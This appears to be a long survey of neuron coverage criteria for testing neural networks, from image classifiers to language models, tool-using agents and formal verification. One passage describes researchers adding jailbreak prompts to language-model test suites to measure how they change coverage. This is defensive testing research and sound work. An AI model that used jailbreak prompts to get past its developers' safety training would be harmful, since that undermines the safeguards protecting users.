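DeepXplore searches for inputs that make networks disagree and that activate new neurons, so either goal could be responsible when it finds a failure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that the search for wrong answers is more likely responsible. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. If failures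 are nearly everywhere, a search that aims for them will succeed whether or not it visits new parts of the space. In one of Pei and colleagues' own experiments, DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term switched on, which fits this argument.

An experiment by Yan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for making adversarial examples. PGD repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. They modified PGD to also limit the change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all eight of their networks.

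They also found that coverage can rise without any failures. When they counted patterns of the two most active neurons in each layer, ordinary images added almost as many new patterns as adversarial ones did.

Yan and colleagues also compared PGD with DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, and generated 1,000 images with each method for each network. DeepHunter's images fooled the networks 62 to 94% of the time and PGD's 89 to 100%. DeepHunter had the higher rate on only one of the eight networks. On average, its largest change to any pixel was 3 to 100 times greater than PGD's, although Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an ideal measure of quality. DeepHunter can rotate or shift an image, which changes many pixels a lot without changing what the image shows.

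Comparing PGD with DeepHunter shows more about their search methods than about coverage. PGD calculates which way to change each pixel, while DeepHunter applies predefined alterations and keeps those that raise coverage. Comparing PGD with the version that limits coverage is more informative, because the two use the same search method and differ only in whether they limit coverage.

### Robustness after retraining

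Programmers fix the faults that tests reveal in ordinary software. The usual equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it on the inputs it got wrong. So a coverage measure could be useful if retraining on high-coverage tests made a network more robust, meaning less likely to change its answer when someone alters the input slightly.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether coverage and robustness were correlated in 100 networks. They first trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 11 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the original data plus the adversarial examples from each method, which produced another 75 networks. The study took more than 6,100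 GPU hours.

They measured robustness in two ways. The first, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. For a fully connected layer, they added up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and used the largest sum. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 has a sum of 3, so if neither of its inputs changes by more than 0.1, its output can't change by more than 0.3. In a simple layered network, multiplying the layers' constants gives the network's constant. The second measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how far an input can move in any direction before the network's answer could change. A robust network has a low Lipschitz constant and a high CLEVER score.

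For each dataset, Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through all the networks. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (τ between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Strong activation coverage was the only criterion that correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

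This first comparison is little help in choosing tests, because it used the same test images on different networks. Networks in which those images activated more neurons were slightly less robust, but this could be due to differences in their design.

The second comparison, which is more relevant here, was between how much the adversarial examples had raised each retrained network's coverage and how much retraining had raised its robustness. The increase in coverage did not correlate positively with the increase in robustness for any coverage criterion. The only significant correlation was negative, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

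The study included 42 retrained networks for digits and 33 for photographs. With so few, a correlation below about 0.2 would usually not be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship, though a strong one is unlikely. Dong and colleagues suggest that the analogy with fixing bugs fails because retraining can produce a rather different network, whereas fixing a bug usually leaves most of the program unchanged.

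Yan and colleagues used eight networks for digits, small photographs and house numbers. From a large collection of adversarial examples, they picked the 250 that raised coverage most, added them to the training data and retrained the network. They did this ten times, adding 2,500 images in total. Coverage grew, but none of their eleven measures of how well the network withstood attacks improved steadily. Across all the networks, no correlation between a coverage criterion and one of these measures was stronger than 0.4 in either direction.

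The experiment had limited room to show an effect. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so adding 2,500 enlarges it by about 4%. Some coverage measures started above 98%, and neuron coverage with a low threshold started at 100%.

They also compared retraining on coverage-guided test images with retraining on PGD images. The table shows the accuracy of three of the networks afterwards.

| Network | Retrained on | Ordinary images | DeepHunter's images | PGD's images |
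| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 (digits) | Coverage-guided images | 98.7% | 90.3% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 (digits) | PGD images | 97.6% | 91.3% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | Coverage-guided images | 75.4% | 60.5% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | PGD images | 86.7% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| SADL-1 (house numbers) | Coverage-guided images | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| SADL-1 (house numbers) | PGD images | 85.8% | 71.3% | 46.6% |

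Retraining on coverage-guided images gave these networks practically no protection against PGD. Retraining on PGD images helped against PGD, but for the photograph and house-number datasets it slightly lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images. So a network mainly learned to resist the kind of alteration it had seen in training. This could also explain why early reports found improved accuracy after retraining, even if coverage played no part.

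Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), using nine networks and four datasets, including higher-resolution satellite images. They again found that robustness didn't rise steadily with coverage and that methods like PGD uncovered more failures than coverage-guided ones.

To separate the effect of coverage from that of the kind of alteration, they also divided the coverage-guided tests into those that had raised coverage and those that hadn't, and retrained networks on each group. They found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting networks. This is better evidence than the comparison with PGD, because both groups came from coverage-guided tools. If coverage mattered much for retraining, the networks retrained on the first group should have been better.

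Yang and colleagues disagree with Yan and colleagues about why PGD training doesn't fix the failures that DeepHunter finds. Yan and colleagues attributed this to DeepHunter making alterations that PGD can't, such as rotation and blurring. Yang and colleagues built a version of DeepHunter that makes only changes PGD can make, such as slightly altering pixel values. PGD training still didn't fix the failures this version found, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

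### Raising coverage on purpose

PGD and similar attacks don't change neuron coverage much, which makes the effect of coverage hard to study. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore modified PGD and another standard attack to raise coverage. They added a term to each attack's objective that penalises uneven activations within a layer, so that inactive neurons become more active. A weight sets how much this term counts relative to fooling the network.

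They used four networks that classify digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car. They generated 2,095 test suites, altering 100 images for each, divided evenly among the classes. For the steering networks, they treated each 2-degree range of steering angle as a class. They scored each suite's ability to find failures by the share of its altered images that the network got wrong.

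They also measured how natural the images looked, using two standard scores for generated images, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They didn't measure naturalness for digits, because the scores rely on features of natural scenes. Each row of the table covers 64 combinations of network, attack, coverage threshold and, for naturalness, score, although a few combinations gave no result. Positive correlations favour coverage.

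| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations | Range of averages across networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found | 2 | 33 | −0.38 to 0.10 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 | −0.53 to 0.15 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 | 0.01 to 0.35 |

Most of the average correlations between neuron coverage and failures are close to zero. The averages for the spread of answers are all slightly positive, which means that higher coverage went with a more even spread. These results are less clear-cut than the summary by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who say that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

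The results also varied widely between networks and even between thresholds. In one digit network under one attack, the correlation between coverage and failures was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. In one of the photograph networks, coverage had a moderate positive correlation with failures in five of the eight combinations. The safest conclusion is that coverage alone did not reliably predict which of these test suites would find more failures.

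Other results fit the negative summary better. When Harel-Canada and colleagues gave the coverage term no weight, their attacks fooled the networks 65% of the time on average. The rate fell to 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. However, adding any second goal, such as making the images bluer, would probably have lowered the rate too.

They also show how raising coverage can distort a test suite. They took 30 images of each digit that a network labelled correctly, and altered them to raise coverage. Neuron coverage rose by about 40%, to 0.34, but the network now labelled 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons in this network than other digits do, so the method could raise coverage by making other digits look like an 8 to the network. (Harel-Canada and colleagues also report an evenness score of 0.26 for these answers, on a scale from 0 to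 1. That figure doesn't fit, because ten-class answers with 45% in one class score at least 0.29.)

Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined tests from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, an earlier tool for testing driving networks, because it would be unfair to judge coverage only by a method built for their study. Coverage had no strong positive correlation with any of the three properties for DeepXplore, and had one only with the spread of answers for DeepTest. Many of the images from these tools were driving scenes that had become completely white but kept the original steering angle as the right answer. No driver could work out that angle from a white image, so a "failure" on it isn't evidence of a fault.

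They also raise a more general problem. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image of both activates both neurons, so a tool that only tries to maximise neuron coverage can skip images with only one of them.

### Coverage and input diversity

Some comparisons are more favourable to coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* found that structural measures, such as neuron coverage, and non-structural ones, such as surprise coverage, complement each other. A tester who uses both may therefore notice weaknesses in a test suite that neither would reveal alone.

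In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with the diversity of the input images, which testers can measure without looking inside the network. They grouped similar misclassified inputs into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. A network that mislabels 50 photographs of lorries in snow, for example, probably has one problem, not 50. They found that the diversity of image features was a more reliable guide to fault detection than the coverage criteria.

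### NLC, a measure without thresholds

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that the older criteria correlate little with the quality of a test suite, but they think a better criterion can measure it. In their view, the older ones fail because they treat each neuron separately and reduce its activation to a few categories. Neurons in a layer work together, and a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the network's output.

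They illustrate this with a digit network that has only two neurons in one layer. Images of the digit 1 alone maximize the neuron coverage of those two neurons, so images of the other nine digits can't raise it. The older criteria for single neurons may also overlook a change in how two neurons vary together if each neuron's range of activations stays much the same.

Yuan and colleagues list eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Among other things, it should describe activations as continuous numbers, account for correlations between neurons, and have no settings for the user to choose. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how they vary together.

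It uses two standard quantities. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their own means, so it is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance matrix of a layer is a table of these values for every pair of neurons, with the variances on the diagonal. For a layer with m neurons,

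NLC of the layer = sum of the absolute values in the covariance matrix ÷ m²

The NLC of the whole network is the sum over its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On two tests, the first has activations of 1 and 3, and the second has activations of 2 and 6. The first is always 1 away from its mean of 2, so its variance is 1. The second is always 2 away from its mean of 4, so its variance is 4. Their covariance is 2 and appears twice in the covariance matrix, so NLC is (1 + 4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.25.

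Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC on nine networks, including classifiers and generators, that handled data such as images and text. They report that NLC correlates strongly with a test suite's diversity and its ability to reveal faults. They also report that a fuzzer guided by NLC found more errors, and more varied ones, using more natural inputs.

### Problems with NLC as a coverage measure

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion in the usual sense. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped design surprise coverage, which Yuan and colleagues criticise, but readers can check several of their objections with simple arithmetic.

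NLC can fall when a tester adds tests, which can't happen with statement coverage or neuron coverage. Suppose a neuron's activations on two tests are 10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If two more tests produce activations of 5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5. The score is lower even though the new tests may be valuable.

Yuan and colleagues deal with this by updating NLC only when a new input raises it, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 10 and −10 come first, NLC for this neuron is 100 and the other two tests have no effect. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, NLC starts at 25 and ends at 62.5 after the tests with 10 and −10.

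Kim and colleagues ran the standard test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, through three networks in 20 random orders. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest NLC, as a percentage of the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16_BN | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet_V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These gaps are between the highest and lowest of 20 runs, so two typical runs would differ by less. A gap of 10% wouldn't matter if one suite scored twice as high as another, but it could reverse the ranking of two suites that differ by 5%. A tester can avoid the problem by calculating NLC from all the tests at once, but then adding tests can again lower NLC.

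NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues argue that coverage for neural networks isn't directly comparable to code coverage, and that developers should try to raise NLC as far as they can. Kim and colleagues answer that this gives developers no guidance on when they have tested enough. They trace the problem to two of the eight requirements. Dividing activations into sections would give a fixed list of items to cover, but it would discard detail and require the user to choose a setting.

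The size of NLC is also partly arbitrary. A ReLU neuron's weights can be rescaled so that its activations double but the network's answers stay the same. This quadruples the neuron's variance, so NLC rises even though the tests haven't changed. The rescaling can also change neuron coverage.

Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total NLC score in every case they examined, so the total reflects almost nothing about the other layers. They recommend reporting each layer separately, although one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

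Adding up the entries of the covariance matrix also discards much of the information in it. Kim and colleagues give two matrices for three neurons, in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In the first, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values add up to 16 in both matrices, so NLC is the same.

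They suggest the determinant instead, which reflects the volume the activations spread over. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that it takes longer to calculate and would still have NLC's basic problems. The determinant would also be zero for any layer with a neuron that never changes, or with at least as many neurons as tests. Layers can have thousands of neurons, so small test suites would often score zero.

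Kim and colleagues still think NLC could help guide automatic test generation and compare test suites, if researchers fix the problem of falling scores. They consider Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment well designed, but object to the evidence from the experiments that rank whole test suites.

### What makes one test suite better than another

To check whether a measure ranks test suites correctly, researchers need to know the correct ranking. Yuan and colleagues based one ranking on diversity. They compared 10,000 ordinary test images with 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 of those images, and with 100,000 such copies. They assumed that a good measure should score the ordinary images highest, then the larger noisy set, then the smaller one.

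Kim and colleagues object that diversity depends on how one measures it. Two images that look almost identical to a person can produce very different activations. They compared the distribution of activations in noisy sets with the distribution in the full CIFAR-10 test set, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are the same. The difference was about 0.00006 when they chose the 100 starting images at random and about 0.011, roughly 200 times as large, when they took all 100 from one group of similar images. They conclude that a noisy set need not be less diverse.

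But this measure shows how closely a set resembles the full test set on average, not how many different situations it contains. A set of 100 well-chosen images, each repeated 100 times, would also score well, although the copies would add nothing. If diversity means variety in what the photographs show, Yuan and colleagues' ranking of the ordinary images above the noisy copies is still reasonable. Kim and colleagues are more convincing when they say that coverage and diversity are different, because a very varied suite of unusual cases could leave most ordinary ones untested.

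Yuan and colleagues based their other ranking on a set of adversarial examples, which they assumed should score higher than the ordinary test images. They also altered 1,000 test images in the same way, but without changing the network's answers. They assumed this set should score lower than the 10,000 ordinary images because it was smaller and caused no failures. Many older criteria passed the first check, but only NLC passed the second.

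Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is not the same as the ability to find failures. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a failure typically has lower coverage than a full suite in which every test passes. Similarly, a coverage measure that works properly could still give a low score to a set of only adversarial examples.

Kim and colleagues also doubt that the altered images that cause no failures are a weak test set, because the alterations move them closer to the point where the network's answer changes. To check this, they made 101 mutants, which are networks with faults added to imitate common developer mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the mutants, and the altered images exposed 46. This suggests that the altered images are useful, but the difference is small, and Kim and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also don't mention limiting the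 test set to 1,000 images, so theirs may have been larger than the one Yuan and colleagues used.

If adversarial examples are a poor way to judge coverage criteria, part of the case against the older criteria is weaker too. Dong, Yan, Harel-Canada and their colleagues all judged coverage mainly by adversarial attacks, so their results don't rule out that higher coverage helps to find ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong, or mistakes such as badly chosen training settings. The older criteria that report a percentage also avoid NLC's formal problems, because their scores never fall as tests are added and don't depend on the order of the tests.

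This objection doesn't supply the missing evidence for coverage. Ma and colleagues' early results also relied on adversarial examples, so the same objection applies to them. Kim and colleagues compared how many mutants two test sets exposed, but didn't test whether sets with higher coverage expose more. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used natural inputs and still found coverage a poor guide to failures. The white driving scenes and the digits that turned into 8s are also a problem for anyone who generates tests to maximise coverage, however they measure failures.

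Kim and colleagues recommend testing coverage criteria against real faults or, since no comprehensive collection of those exists, against mutants. They also suggest building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests in the previous one, so that their order from weakest to strongest is certain. However, a larger suite will generally have both higher coverage and more chances to expose a fault, even if coverage itself contributes nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes faced the same difficulty with ordinary software. Researchers would therefore also need to compare suites of equal size but different coverage.

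## Neuron coverage in language models

Researchers developed neuron coverage mainly on networks that assign one label to each image. A language model reads text as a series of tokens and usually writes its answer one token at a time. To measure its coverage, a tester therefore has to decide which of the model's internal values count as neurons, how to combine a neuron's activations on different tokens, and what counts as one test.

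### Neurons, tokens and tests

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, followed by a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) take four sets of numbers from each layer: the attention results before and after a final weighted sum, and the middle and final outputs of the feed-forward part. They leave out the numbers attention uses to calculate its scores, but suggest that including these might help separate errors from harmless changes.

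A neuron has a separate activation for every token. Suppose its activations on a text of four tokens are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, and the threshold for coverage is 0.5. The neuron counts as covered if the tester uses the highest activation, but not if the tester uses the average (0.225) or the activation on the last token (0). Ren and colleagues use the average, so a neuron that activates strongly on one word can count as uncovered in a long text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) use the activation on the last token of the prompt in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. In the models they tested, a neuron's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only activations on the last token can reflect the whole prompt.

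A model runs about 200 times to write a 200-token answer, and each run also takes in what it has written so far. A tester can measure coverage on the prompt alone or include some or all of the answer. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers and different coverage. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by always choosing the most probable token.

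### Computing cost

Ren and colleagues give formulas for how the memory and time each criterion needs grow with the size of the model. Their largest model, LLaMA 7B, has 32 layers, each with 11,008 neurons in the middle of its feed-forward part, for a total of 352,256. These neurons alone are enough to show the problem, so the table applies the formulas only to them, with 5,000 tests, and treats the 32 groups as consecutive layers. The figures are based on one bit of memory per item and a billion checks per second.

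| Criterion | Items to cover | Memory | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | 352,256 | 44 kB | 2 seconds |
| Two-way combinations | 7.8 billion | 1 GB | 2.7 hours |
| Three-way combinations | 57 trillion | 7 TB | 1.1 years |
| Four-way combinations | 3.1 × 10^17 | 39,000 TB | 3,100 years |
| Paths through three layers | 3.2 × 10^14 | 40 TB | 6 years |
| Sign-sign coverage | 3.8 billion | 0.5 GB | 98 years |

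A path here consists of one neuron from each of several consecutive layers, with a record of which ones are on. Paths through all 32 layers would give about 10^139 items. Sign-sign coverage needs little memory but requires comparing every test with every other test. Better programs and more computers would make all these measurements faster, but each neuron added to a combination multiplies the work by thousands.

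Ren and colleagues left out t-way coverage. By this estimate, they could feasibly have measured two-way coverage, at least for these neurons, but not three-way coverage.

Criteria that depend on the training data are hard to compute for a different reason. K-multisection and boundary coverage need the range of each neuron's activations on the training data, so someone has to run the model on all of that data again. Zhou and colleagues ruled these criteria out because this would take too long. Saving the internal activations for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 TB. Ren and colleagues kept both criteria, but their results suggest that they calculated the ranges from a small sample.

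### Errors and harmless changes

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria in 11 settings. The tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of classification, such as sorting news stories by topic and judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

Their six models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Five date from 2018 or 2019 and have between 12 million and 1.5 billion parameters (weights and constants). The sixth, LLaMA, dates from 2023 and has 7 billion. Some openly available models released since then have about a trillion, over 100 times as many as LLaMA. Ren and colleagues found similar results from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, which is somewhat reassuring, but a trillion is a larger multiple of 7 billion than 7 billion is of 110 million.

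The main experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made one set of altered copies that the model still got right and another that it got wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. They added each set to the original texts and measured how much coverage rose. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points, for models that write text from left to right, as most chat models do.

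| Criterion | Harmless changes | Changes that cause errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

(Causal coverage is the share of connections between neurons for which a statistical test detects an effect.)

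Ren and colleagues conclude that error-causing texts add only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than harmless ones. They also give a figure of 0.28, and the 33 differences in their results table average 0.23. Whichever is right, about 95% of the increase comes from adding altered texts of any kind. The main exception is neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, which in one type of transformer rose more than twice as much for error-causing texts as for harmless ones. In the other two types, the difference was only 0.2 points.

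The large increases in boundary coverage probably come from running more tests. Suppose the tester calculates each neuron's range from 5,000 examples and then runs 5,000 similar tests. Each neuron's highest activation is equally likely to come from either set, so about half the neurons will exceed their range. With 10,000 tests, the share rises to two thirds. In the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues measured boundary coverage of 45 to 50% on the original texts and 62 to 70% after adding the errors, which is about what 5,000 more ordinary texts would have produced.

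### Variety and balance

Coverage did better at ranking test suites by variety. Adapting a comparison that Yuan and colleagues had made with noisy copies of images, Ren and colleagues measured coverage on 5,000 varied texts, 5,000 near-copies of a small selection of them, and a larger set of near-copies. They expected the varied texts to score highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and setting for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. A random order would match about one time in six. Most of the exceptions in classification involved NLC, or neuron coverage that was already close to 100%.

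They also tested the effect of class balance on coverage, using 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases.

However, testers could find both kinds of difference by counting labels and comparing texts, without looking inside the model. A useful measure would also have to detect differences that testers can't easily see.

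### Searching for failures with coverage

Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide a search for failures. They altered texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words, until they had 10,000 new texts for each method.

| What guided the search | Texts that caused errors |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
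| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the failure rate by 4.56 percentage points, the figure in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 3.35, which doesn't match any row of the table. Neuron coverage alone raised the rate by 0.15 points, which is small enough to be chance.

The combined search found 29% more failures than the random search. A random search could find as many by trying about 12,900 texts instead of 10,000, so guidance saves time only if it adds less than 29% to the time spent on each text. Ren and colleagues give times of 97 to 265 seconds for the guided searches but none for the random one, so it isn't clear whether guidance saved time.

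Coverage may not be responsible for the gain. The guided search kept texts that raised coverage and altered them again, so changes could accumulate, while the random search seems to have altered only the original texts. In a fairer comparison, the random search would also keep some altered texts, chosen at random, and alter them again.

### Coverage of unusual prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested four models, the largest of which, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases of prompts already in the set or 500 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. In the attention layers, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.2% of its original value, and the jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.2%.

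Paraphrases are a weak comparison because they almost repeat existing tests. But Zhou and colleagues also replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts with jailbreak prompts, keeping the total at 1,500, and coverage still rose by 10.7% on average. So the jailbreak prompts activated neurons that the ordinary prompts didn't.

This doesn't mean that coverage detected failures. Coverage also rose, by 5% and 18%, in two models that had no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may be part of the reason. To separate the effect of unusual prompts from that of failures, they would have needed equally unusual prompts that caused no failure, like the harmless changes that Ren and colleagues used.

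The figures are also hard to compare between models because Zhou and colleagues set the activation threshold at 0.1 for the smallest model and 50 for the largest. When they counted patterns of the single most active neuron in each attention layer, 1,500 ordinary prompts produced between 1,474 and 1,500 distinct patterns, so nearly every prompt counted as new behaviour.

They also measured coverage while the models wrote the first ten tokens of their answers. In the three larger models, the difference in coverage between jailbreak prompts and paraphrases shrank as the answer went on. They therefore recommend measuring at the last token of the prompt. This takes little compute, but the result can't depend on anything the model writes afterwards.

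### Coverage of learned features

An uncovered neuron gives testers little idea of what test to add, so some researchers measure the coverage of learned features instead. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each position in the list is a feature and ideally stands for one recognisable concept that another language model can describe in words.

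In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) found 314 features of Llama 3.1 8B, about 1% of the total, that ten common benchmarks fail to activate. One was described as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which is specific enough for someone to write a test for it.

Their method also identified weaknesses that other researchers had documented, and its coverage scores changed little when they randomly dropped a fifth of the examples. These checks suggest the method describes benchmarks consistently, but they don't show that filling the gaps would reveal more failures. Bohacek and colleagues also point out that the method can't detect a gap for a concept the model doesn't represent. For example, a model that had learned nothing about drug interactions would have no feature for them, so the method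 wouldn't reveal that tests for them were missing.

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use feature coverage to choose training data. They count a feature as covered if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold. They report a correlation of 0.95 between a training set's coverage and a model's performance after training on it. On one benchmark, training on 2,000 examples written to fill gaps in coverage roughly matched the results of training on a set of 300,000. These results are good evidence for using feature coverage to choose training data, but they didn't test whether it helps to find faults.

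Feature coverage can also be too easy to achieve. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), thousands of prompts activated over 99% of the features in several autoencoders attached to a model's first layer. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where some features are rare or may never activate.

### How many prompts there are

LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^100 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, or about 3 × 10^450. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 prompts. Covering arrays don't reduce this to a practical number, because trying every combination of tokens in any three positions takes at least 32,000^3 prompts, or about 33 trillion.

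For some prompts, testers can cover a list of requirements instead. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) does this for prompts that ask a model to write a program, using a language model's attention to estimate how well a set of tests covers what the prompt asked for. Tests chosen this way found over 30% more faults than tests chosen by code coverage. But the faults were in the generated programs, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to other prompts.

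### Agents that use tools

An agent is a system in which a language model can use tools, such as programs that read files or send messages. Each tool's result becomes part of the model's next input. With ten tools and 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences of tools, not counting the different instructions each tool could receive and the results it could return. The tester may not control those results, for example if a tool returns the contents of a web page. The order matters, since copying a file and then deleting it has a different effect from deleting it first.

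The simplest measure for agents is tool coverage, the share of available tools that the tests use at least once. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), the tests use three of an agent's ten tools, so tool coverage is 30%. The measure has the same weakness as statement coverage, because one trivial call to a tool counts as much as a hundred varied ones. *AgentAssay* acknowledges this and adds four other measures, one of which addresses the variety of inputs.

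Other proposals cover the connections between parts of a system. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a group of agents as a graph. Its four criteria record which agents the tests have reached, which permitted and restricted tool connections the tests have exercised, and which agents have passed work to others. A test suite can satisfy all four while trying few sequences of actions. *VeriGrey* (2026) records the sequence of tool calls and uses it to decide which inputs to alter next.

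*Skill Coverage* (2026) breaks the written instructions that tell an agent how to do a task into rules, each with a condition and an expected behaviour. It then uses a language model to judge from the record of a test whether the condition arose and what the agent did. *Skill Coverage* compares a sample of these judgements with those of human annotators. This checks whether the judgements are accurate, but not whether test suites with higher coverage find more failures.

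*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) examines how well rules derived from existing safety benchmarks hold up against newly generated cases of unsafe tool use. It finds that generating more cases brings testing closer to broad coverage, but describes complete coverage as unattainable in practice.

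Every agent includes ordinary code, called the harness, that passes information between the model and its tools. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measures how well developers' own tests cover the decisions in this code that depend on the model's output. The paper groups these decisions by purpose, and the best-covered group was decisions about handling tool actions. Even there, the tests tried both outcomes for only 63 of 165 decisions and neither outcome for 64. A coverage gap in the harness means the same thing as in any other program, and developers can close much of it by writing tests that supply the missing model outputs, without running the model.

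## Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For a ReLU network, the proof has to account for every activation pattern that those inputs can produce, so in this sense it is a complete form of path coverage. A test checks one of the inputs in a linear region, whereas a proof covers all of them at once, even if there are infinitely many. The user has to write both the set and the property as formulas, and the proof doesn't apply to inputs outside the set.

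### How a verifier works

A verifier for ReLU networks typically works as follows.

1. The user states a range for each input and a property that the output should have.
2. The verifier calculates a range for each neuron's total, layer by layer.
3. The verifier treats a neuron whose total can't be negative as on and one whose total can't be positive as off, and replaces both kinds with a linear formula.
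4. If the resulting range of outputs doesn't settle the question, the verifier picks a neuron that could still be on or off and treats the two possibilities as separate cases.
5. It repeats this within each case until it has proved the property in all of them or found a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

This method is called branch-and-bound. When the bounds settle a case, they settle every activation pattern in it at once, so the verifier rarely has to examine patterns individually.

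The earlier two-neuron network is small enough to verify by hand. It computes h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, x − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. It should put every x above 0.5 in class A, which requires y to be above 0.5. Three tests covered all its paths but missed a fault. Suppose we ask a verifier to prove that y is above 0.5 for every x from 1 to 2.

The total of h1 is x, which is always positive here, so h1 = x. The total of h2 is x − 1, which is never negative, so h2 = x − 1. Neither neuron needs splitting, and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The verifier then looks for an x in the range where 2 − x is at most 0.5, and every x from 1.5 to 2 qualifies. It might return x = 2, where y is 0. Anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input.

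For x from 0.6 to 1.4, the total of h2 runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the verifier may have to split.

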